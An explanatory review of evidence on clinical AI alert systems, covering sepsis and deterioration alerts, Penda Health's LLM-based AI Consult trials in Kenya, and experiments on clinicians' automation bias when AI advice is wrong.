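A sepsis model from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic records, was an early disappointment. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold tested, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, although it flagged 18 percent of all stays. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model. Its effect on patients was still hard to establish in 2026, according to *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical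 workflow*.

TREWS, a rival system, looked more promising. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it at five hospitals, in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But every patient had an alert, and the groups depended on how clinicians responded. Staff may have responded faster when sepsis was easier to recognise or the ward was less busy, and either could improve survival even if TREWS had no effect.

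Later studies used better designs. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covered 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where nurses and doctors received an alert when a patient's risk score, the Epic Deterioration Index, crossed a threshold. The researchers compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. Patients with almost the same score should be about equally ill, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. The alert was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point fall in the share of patients who needed a rapid response team or intensive care, or whose heart or breathing stopped.

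Advice that clinicians are free to ignore can save lives. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial summarised in NEJM Journal Watch. Researchers assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, either to usual care or to a warning system that analysed nurses' notes and other entries in real time. Staff saw the patient's level of risk and decided what to do. In-hospital mortality was 0.55 percent in units with the system and 0.95 percent in the others, a difference of one death per 250 admissions.

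These results are better than those for kidney injury alerts, possibly because staff can do more in response. Doctors have few proven treatments to offer a patient whose kidneys are failing, but a nurse who learns that a patient is getting worse can check on the patient and call for help.

### Sending the warning straight to the response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that a score above 60 sends a notification to the phones of the hospital's rapid response team. The software withholds the notification if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has set off a similar alert in the past six hours. According to Becker's Hospital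 Review, the group chose to alert the team rather than the patient's main doctor or bedside nurse.

In a study of 23,132 patients, Thomas Nahass and colleagues (2026) compared high-risk patients treated before and after 11 hospitals introduced the system. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the death rate fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent. The risk-adjusted odds of death were 18 percent lower. Response teams attended 37.5 percent of high-risk stays, up from 25.3 percent, without a significant rise in transfers to intensive care.

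A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the notifications reduced deaths, because other things changed too, so Pennic is wrong to write that the study "proved" it. *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a 2024 news item from AONL, an organisation of nurse leaders, mentions that the hospital group also introduced a sepsis alert and a process for reviewing deaths. The hospitals were moving to a new record system in the same period. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications.

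The definition of "high-risk" could also have affected the result. If staff began measuring vital signs more often, more patients with a brief abnormality might have scored above 60. Suppose 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients died before the change. Adding 242 milder cases who all survived would lower the death rate from 23.1 to 18.6 percent without preventing any deaths. Risk adjustment should correct for some of this, but only as far as the recorded data show how ill patients were.

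The number of extra team visits is another reason for caution. Teams attended about 12 more stays per 100, and deaths fell by 4.5 per 100. If the extra visits caused the whole fall, more than one in three would have had to save a life. Earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway may also have helped, but the other changes seem more likely to have contributed.

Even if the whole package saved lives, the study doesn't show that removing the advisory step did. It compared hospitals before the system with hospitals that had all of it, and had no group in which nurses received the same scores and could choose whether to call the team. A fair test would randomly assign wards to notify either the nurse or the team, with the same score, threshold and training.

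The system was also less automatic than it sounds, because people still made some of the decisions. All the high-risk patients had crossed the threshold, but response teams attended fewer than two in five of their stays. The rules for holding back notifications explain some of the difference. In other cases, the team probably looked at the notification and decided not to come. If so, the hospitals had moved the decision from busy ward staff to people whose main job is to respond to emergencies, a form of role tailoring.

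Unusually accurate predictions can't explain the improvement. When comparing a patient who will deteriorate with one who won't, the Epic index gives the first patient a higher score about 81 percent of the time. The National Early Warning Score, which uses no AI, does so 83 percent of the time. If the New Jersey results are real, they probably depend more on who received the warning and what that person could do about it.

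Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. In New Jersey, they took more visits from the response team as a sign that the system was working. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* counted such a visit as a bad outcome. If ward doctors in that study responded to the alert themselves and no longer needed the team, part of the 10.4-point improvement could reflect a change in who came to the bedside. Mortality is a better basis for comparing the two systems.

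### Training a model on overrides

In all these redesigns, developers still decide what the system advises. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the system learn from clinicians' overrides instead. The idea comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's choices between possible answers. A doctor who rejects a recommendation and does something else has also chosen between two options, and the patient's later health is evidence of which was better.

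Singh and colleagues recognise that not every override means the advice was bad. They sort overrides into five types:

- **Context:** the clinician knows something that is not in the record.
- **Judgment:** the clinician has the same information and disagrees.
- **Workflow:** the clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools to act now.
- **Protocol:** a local rule requires something else.
- **Capability:** the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice.

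The last type matters because it could lead to what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a simple learning system stops giving good advice because doctors override it. In their example, the software recommends a heart failure drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission, but 35 of 50 primary care doctors override the advice because they are unsure how to start the drug. A system that counted each override as evidence against the drug would stop recommending it, although the doctors needed support, not different advice.

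Their solution is to estimate each clinician's skill in each area of medicine and give more weight to the choices of skilled clinicians. The model assumes that

probability of preferring the alternative = σ(β × (value of the alternative − value of the advice))

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β rises with skill. Suppose the alternative is better by one unit. A skilled clinician with a β of 2.9 would choose it 95 percent of the time, while a novice with a β of 0.5 would choose it 62 percent of the time. The skilled clinician's choice is therefore much better evidence.

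The main objection is that many clinicians override alerts without reading them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recommendations, 300 are right. Doctors read 40 percent and judge those perfectly, but dismiss the other 60 percent unread. They will override 880 recommendations, and 600 of those overrides (68 percent) will contain no information about the advice. They will also reject 180 of the 300 correct recommendations.

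Weighting by skill doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. If an expert cardiologist dismisses a correct warning unread at the end of a shift, the model would treat the click as strong evidence against the warning because it came from an expert. Singh and colleagues say that acceptance is nearly uninformative from a clinician who accepts almost everything, but none of their five types of override covers a clinician who rejects advice by reflex. The closest is the workflow type, which they would remove from the training data. The system would have to infer which overrides are of that type from patterns of behaviour, because clinicians don't label them.

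The proposal suits the care of long-term illness better than it suits pop-up alerts. A doctor who manages the same patients for years sees similar recommendations repeatedly, and the system can check later whether blood pressure fell or the patient was admitted to hospital. Those results could correct some of the errors from careless clicks. But patients whose doctors override advice may differ from other patients in ways that also affect their health, so outcomes don't reliably show whether the advice was right. Singh and colleagues developed the framework while working on a live system, and tests of its specific predictions are still under way.

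Their stated goal is fewer overrides, which they expect once the recommendations reflect the judgment that used to lead doctors to override them. But overrides would also fall if the system learned not to issue alerts about dangers that doctors habitually dismiss. To find out which had happened, reviewers would have to check the records of patients who no longer trigger an alert.

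## Do clinicians follow alerts from language models that are usually right?

Clinicians act on most serious alerts from a large language model (LLM), but they often follow only part of the advice. The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its alert system, AI Consult, uses an LLM to check each patient's record for mistakes. Reviewers judged nine in ten of its serious alerts sound, so if clinicians override older alerts mainly because most of those are irrelevant, they should readily follow these.

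Clinical officers see most of Penda's patients. They have a three-year diploma and a year of supervised practice, and they diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask. They probably have more to gain from advice than the hospital doctors studied in most research on alerts.

### The version officers had to ask

When Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024, it gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that officers used it in 21.7 percent of 258,106 visits over eight months, and that use rose from 4 to 47 percent. The researchers warned that overconfident clinicians will underuse a tool that gives advice only on request, which was also a weakness of the early expert systems.

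In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers did click the button. The advice fitted local guidelines in 99 percent of the visits, but officers left their notes unchanged in 62 percent. Many of those notes needed no change, but 547 of the 1,469 contained a safety concern before the officer asked for advice. In 420 of these 547 visits, the officer kept to the risky course, and in 362 of those the tool had given helpful advice.

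Officers also followed 58 percent of the harmful advice but only 22 percent of the beneficial advice. This gap is less alarming than it looks. When the researchers rechecked the cases of major concern, they found that many were debatable and that in most, the LLM had failed to object to something, such as a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. An officer follows that kind of advice by doing nothing, but has to change the plan to follow beneficial advice.

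### Green, yellow and red

In January 2025 Penda released a version that runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The record has fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. When the officer finishes a field and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

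- **Green** means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

Yellow is therefore a passive alert and red a soft stop.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The alert flagged the boy's raised heart rate and advised checking his heart. Njeri heard a murmur and referred the boy to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. A drug interaction rule could not have produced this alert, because no drug was involved.

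Penda spent months adjusting the system to avoid alert fatigue. It first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. In another early design, closing a red alert counted as leaving a field, which triggered a new check and sometimes another pop-up. Penda added the green tick because officers had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

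The hardest choice was how serious a problem had to be to trigger a red alert. Penda set this threshold by describing each colour in the model's instructions, with examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, stayed red because they affect every later decision. Gaps in the patient's history set off too many red alerts, so Penda relaxed that rule, giving up some correct alerts to keep officers attentive to the rest. Korom and colleagues accept that the alerts about history were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the officers' work too much.

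### Alerts left in red

Penda gave the new version to a random half of the officers at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other officers, the software recorded its alerts without showing them, so Korom and colleagues could compare officers who saw the alerts with officers who did not.

The main measure of response was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of any part of the record was still red. If an officer changes the plan after a red alert, the software checks the record again, and the colour should improve. A visit left in red means the officer did not see the alert, did not read it or chose not to act on it.

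In the first month, officers with the tool left nearly as many visits in red as those without it. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, so inaccurate advice was not the main problem. Managers who watched officers at work found that the advice often arrived too late because the software was slow. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines.

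An infant who died that month had come in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model produced several red alerts recommending another check of the child's breathing and oxygen treatment. Red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the officer saw these.

Penda's engineers made the software faster, and its managers began a campaign to get officers to use it. A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others. Penda also told officers their own left-in-red rates and which tenth of their peers they fell into. Many were surprised by how they compared.

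| Share of visits | Officers | Start of study | End of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in red | With alerts | 35–40% | 20% |
| Left in red | Without alerts | 35–40% | 40% |
| First check red | With alerts | 45% | 35% |
| First check red | Without alerts | 45–50% | 45–50% |

The model was the same throughout, so a better model can't explain the change. How much coaching contributed is less clear, because Penda also fixed the software and refined the instructions in the same period. The officers with the highest left-in-red rates improved at first but then slipped back.

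The measure is also weak because the software checks only the record, so an officer can clear some red alerts by typing more. Officers who know that managers rank them have a reason to do so. Korom and colleagues did find that the colours tracked quality, as independent physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits left in red, 54 percent in yellow and 34 percent in green. But a visit may end in green because the case was easy, so these figures don't show that turning a red alert green helps the patient.

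### Fewer errors in the notes

The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had the tool. After the first month, officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. In the first month the reductions were 6 and 4 percent, and either could have been due to chance.

The later figures amount to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. They imply that treatment errors fell from about 57 to 49 percent of visits, so the reviewing physicians still found fault with about half of the treatment plans. These physicians often disagreed with each other. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.22 and 0.29, compared with at least 0.79 in the earlier studies of overrides. Because the reviewers did not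 know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreements are more likely to have hidden a benefit than to have created one.

The improvement came with longer visits. The median was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the difference was largest in visits with many checks.

Patients whose officers had the tool did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of them were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had this follow-up information for fewer than four in ten patients. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones.

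OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda, so an independent test of the effect on patients was important.

### Why the trial's two results point in opposite directions

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial at all 16 clinics. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis.

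Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment, however, the estimated odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That interval is also compatible with no effect or slight harm.

The raw and adjusted results probably differ because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23 percent of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9 percent of the others, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2 percent of the AI Consult group and 13 percent of the others. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with a larger share of its patients there will have a higher overall failure rate. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse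 a result.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

Patients do better with the tool at each clinic, but the total is worse because most of the patients treated with the tool went to the clinic where failures were more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjusted analysis accounted for differences among clinics and among officers, so it compared the groups more fairly. The paradox is an inferred explanation, because Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio for each clinic rather than its failure rate.

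Michigan Public describes a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, although the raw number of failures was slightly higher with AI Consult. The adjusted result is the better estimate, but it isn't evidence that the tool worked. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than it seems because the statistical model pulled each clinic's estimate towards the average.

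The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 percent, so it was too small to detect a modest benefit. The estimated effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial may also have understated the tool's effect, because it started four days after the earlier study ended and some officers in the control group may already have learned from the tool.

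Officers with AI Consult wrote better notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, their odds of getting a higher rating from reviewers for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times those of officers without it. But there was no clear difference in how officers used antibiotics for fever or started treatment for high blood pressure. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some notes may have been better even though the care was much the same.

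Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, offers a different explanation in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Many common illnesses get better on their own, so even much better decisions may have little effect on outcomes. Both explanations could be right.

### What happened after 1,000 red alerts

The trial also gives the most direct evidence on whether clinicians follow good alerts. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8 percent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The table combines the panel's ratings with what officers did, using counts from the trial's flow diagram.

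| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **195 (19.5%)** | **573 (57.3%)** | **232 (23.2%)** |

Officers showed some ability to tell good advice from bad, rejecting 40 percent of the unsafe advice and 22 percent of the safe advice. But they fully followed about a fifth of each kind, and they rejected a quarter of the advice the panel rated most highly.

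The panel considered 71.6 percent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Most of these, 487 of 716, were decisions to follow the advice partly, so 71.6 percent is not the share of alerts that officers ignored. The panel accepted 180 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, 86 of the 573 to follow it partly, and 18 of the 232 to reject it.

That standard is strict, since an officer who changes the drug but skips a recommended test may have a good reason that isn't in the notes, such as a patient who can't pay. The panel may also have missed advice that was correct but unnecessary, because it rated whether advice was safe and appropriate rather than whether the patient needed it. Njeri told Michigan Public that the recommendations are helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

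Whether clinicians followed these alerts more often than older ones depends on how partial compliance is counted. Officers rejected 23 percent of the red alerts outright, compared with a pooled override rate of about 80 percent for drug interaction alerts. But they did not fully follow 80.5 percent of the red alerts. Neither figure is directly comparable with an override rate, because override rates are based on clicks, while the Kenyan panel compared the advice with the final record. An interaction alert also usually concerns one order, while following a red alert may mean asking another question, ordering a test and prescribing a different drug.

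The difference is clearer in the share of refusals that were mistaken. In most studies of older alerts, reviewers agreed with more than half of the overrides, but the Kenyan panel agreed with only 8 percent of the outright refusals. Reviewers also judged most overrides of the closely tailored kidney alerts in Boston to be mistaken. Accurate alerts seem to lead to fewer refusals, but a much larger share of those refusals are mistakes.

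### When workers follow the advice and patients do no better

Health workers in Nigeria often changed their care plans after feedback from a language model, with little sign that patients benefited. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested the model's advice at two outpatient clinics. A health worker drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after seeing the feedback. Physicians at the clinic then examined and treated the same patients, and assessed both plans without knowing which was which.

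The health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients and were happy with the advice. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The advice led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia. It did not significantly increase the number of cases of these conditions detected.

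This is a reason to be careful with the Kenyan results, which also relied on physicians reading notes. An LLM and a reviewer who both work from the same notes can agree on a plan that fits the notes but not the patient, for example because the health worker missed a symptom. In the Nigerian study, someone examined the patient again, which avoided this problem, but the study covered only two clinics.

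Other recent studies in live care provide less evidence about whether clinicians follow advice. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) reports good ratings from 29 physicians and medical students over five days, but nobody checked whether the answers were accurate. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-stage evaluation of advice on newborn care at two public facilities in Kenya. Formal approval was also rare. According to *Blocking the Reflection*, only one LLM system for decisions about individual patients counted as a medical device in the European Union in January 2026.

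### Would a stronger model change the results?

Both studies of the automatic version of AI Consult used GPT-4o, and much stronger models have been released since. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because models that reason at length would have given their advice too late. The system can use any model, so Penda could replace GPT-4o without redesigning the alerts.

A stronger model should give unsafe advice less often and misread fewer notes. In the review of the first version, GPT-4o took "FGC", short for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. A stronger model should also notice problems that GPT-4o missed. Korom and colleagues describe three safety incidents in which the tool failed to suggest a safer course, one involving a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. If a stronger model also judged better which problems deserve a red alert, it could interrupt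 clinicians less often and more usefully.

Safer advice alone would do little to increase compliance. If a new model made all 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, and officers responded to them as they did to the 918 that already were, they would fully follow about 16 more pieces of good advice. If officers had instead fully followed all the good advice that GPT-4o gave, they would have followed 738 more. This comparison leaves out any effect of accuracy on trust, which could be important. Officers using the first version said they lost confidence when it recommended things that did not suit their clinics, so a model that rarely did this might persuade them more often.

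Physicians don't always accept correct advice, even when their own answer is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a laboratory study in which physicians whose first answer was wrong adopted correct LLM advice 64 percent of the time, even though they had no patients waiting.

A stronger model also can't use a symptom that nobody recorded, supply a test the clinic doesn't have or give timely advice to an officer who writes the notes after the patient has left. Its effect on patients would still be hard to measure. A trial the size of the Kenyan one would probably detect a halving of treatment failures, but that large a benefit is possible only if better advice during a single visit could prevent half of them. Detecting a smaller benefit would still take more than 100,000 patients.

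## When do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Clinicians are most likely to follow wrong advice when it looks well supported, and they often miss problems that a system fails to flag. In experiments, doctors regularly give up a correct answer because a computer offered a wrong one, even though they dismiss most alerts in practice.

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a doctor follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a doctor misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Override rates don't measure either kind of error, because the software logs the first as an acceptance and has no alert to log for the second.

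### Heart tracings and mammograms

Electrocardiogram machines, which trace the heart's electrical activity, have long printed a computer's interpretation beside the tracing. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, gave 30 residents tracings with and without this interpretation. When the computer was wrong, residents agreed with its mistake about two thirds of the time if they saw the interpretation and about one third if they didn't. Roughly half of the errors they made with the interpretation would have happened without it.

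Early evidence that clinicians can miss what software fails to flag came from mammography. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Readers who used it found fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked than readers who worked without it. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, found that the software slightly helped most of the 50 readers find easier cancers, but that the six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult ones when they used it.

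Newer systems can have the same effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test, so the study is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

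The much larger MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI support, found no sign of net harm. If radiologists had relied too heavily on the AI to flag cancers, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds in the AI group. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the AI did not flag them, but the AI's help in finding others at least offset those misses.

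Omission is harder to study when a system covers all of primary care, because nobody has a list of everything it should have flagged. In Kenya, independent physicians found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended with AI Consult's green tick.

### Trained physicians and flawed answers

In 2026 NEJM AI published a randomised trial that tested whether physicians who had studied the weaknesses of LLMs could resist the models' mistakes. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

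Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, conventional reference sources, or both. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 percent. Since only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the drop in those cases was probably about twice the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of physicians in both groups consulted the model, although using it was optional.

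The course did not prevent the errors from affecting physicians' diagnoses, but it may have reduced the damage. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show how untrained physicians would have done. The trial also had no group without advice, so we can't tell whether the flawed recommendations made physicians' diagnoses worse than they would have been alone, or whether these physicians only missed the help that the other group received.

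### Citations that make a wrong answer convincing

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published in August 2026, can better separate those two possibilities because every physician answered alone before seeing any advice. The 46 participants, who all worked with skin disease, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the option chosen by CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

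Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with advice from CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study's counts imply that CORA itself was right about 87.5 percent of the time, so physicians would have scored higher by copying its answer every time.

Physicians' response to CORA depended heavily on the citations. The table covers the cases in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

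| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right | Kept their own answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A cited passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. The researchers think physicians often missed this, so citations that should have helped them check the answer made them less critical of it.

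This is plausible, but the study shows only an association. Nobody randomly assigned good and bad citations, and physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. Some questions have a wrong answer that is easy to defend, and on those a physician might find the citations convincing and feel less sure of the original answer even if the citations had no effect. The 35 percent figure also rests on only 23 decisions.

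### How often does the AI have to be right?

Following advice at these rates can reduce errors overall even though it introduces some new ones. Whether it does depends on how often the AI is right in cases where either the AI or the clinician is right, but not both. The thresholds below are calculated from the reported rates and are not results from the study.

Call that share *p*. If *a* is the share of correct advice that physicians adopt and *r* is the share of wrong advice that they resist, they gain *p* × *a* correct answers per disagreement and lose (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*). The two are equal when

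*p* = (1 − *r*) ÷ (*a* + 1 − *r*)

For physicians to do better than they would by ignoring the AI, it has to be right more often than a certain threshold. With citations that seemed supportive, that threshold is 0.652 ÷ (0.769 + 0.652), or about 46 percent. Without them, it is 0.08 ÷ (0.34 + 0.08), or about 19 percent.

Physicians who followed advice at random would have a figure of 50 percent, so 46 percent means they could barely tell correct advice from wrong advice when it seemed well cited. When it didn't, they could tell the difference much better, but they also rejected two thirds of the correct advice.

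In the study, CORA's accuracy was well above both thresholds. It was right in 84 percent of these disagreements when a citation seemed supportive and in 67 percent when none did. Physicians gained a net 78 correct answers in the first situation and 15 in the second.

The same system could make a better doctor less accurate. Suppose a specialist is right 97 percent of the time, the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When only one of them is right, it is the AI 22 percent of the time. The specialist would lose accuracy by responding as the physicians did when the AI's answers seemed well cited, and would gain very slightly by responding as they did to its other answers.

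Making advice more convincing is worthwhile only if the AI is right in more than about 57 percent of its disagreements with physicians. If physicians responded to all advice as they did to answers that seemed well cited, they would adopt 43 percentage points more of the correct advice than under the more cautious pattern, but also 57 points more of the wrong advice.

These figures hold only if all mistakes are equally harmful. As with hard stops, the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If abandoning a right answer does three times as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, the thresholds rise from 46 to 72 percent and from 19 to 41 percent.

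They are also imprecise. Uncertainty about how well physicians resist wrong answers that seem well cited could alone put the 46 percent threshold anywhere from about 38 to 52 percent.

### Patients who contradicted the AI

The physicians who used CORA never learned which of its answers were wrong. In principle, seeing whether patients recover should correct misplaced trust. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, July 2026). Each physician reviewed 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. Before each decision, the physician saw an AI label rating the patient as highly or poorly sensitive to the drug, and afterwards learned whether the patient had recovered.

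The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either group in the second.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Poorly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
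| Rated effectiveness for the "highly sensitive" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for the "poorly sensitive" (0–100) | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

If physicians in the first experiment had treated both groups at the higher rate, about five more of each physician's 30 "poorly sensitive" patients would have recovered. In the second experiment, physicians believed in both the drug and the label, although both were useless.

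Following the label could make it look accurate. Because physicians in the first experiment treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65 percent of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48 percent of the others. A physician who looked only at recoveries in each group would have thought the label was right. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. This effect can't explain the second experiment, in which 70 percent of patients recovered whatever the physician did.

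The experiments are a harsh test because physicians had no medical history to weigh against the label and no warning that the AI might be wrong. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI could be reasonable in those circumstances, since doctors usually work with classifications that others have tested. The physicians' ratings are harder to excuse, because they were meant to reflect what the physicians had learned from 60 patients.

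Enthusiasm for AI doesn't seem to explain the result. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable, or felt more positive about AI in general, were not significantly more influenced by the label. No group received the same labels from a human source. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI.

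### Physicians who improved on bad advice

Other physicians did much better than the advice they received. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The AI's recommendations had looked better than doctors' decisions across thousands of past patients, but not in complicated cases, which the researchers chose for the experiment. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

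Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice in 56.3 percent of decisions. Always following the recommendation would have lowered that to 31.8 percent. Physicians without AI chose optimally in 47.1 percent of decisions, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that physicians can avoid much of the harm from bad advice, but not that the advice helped them.

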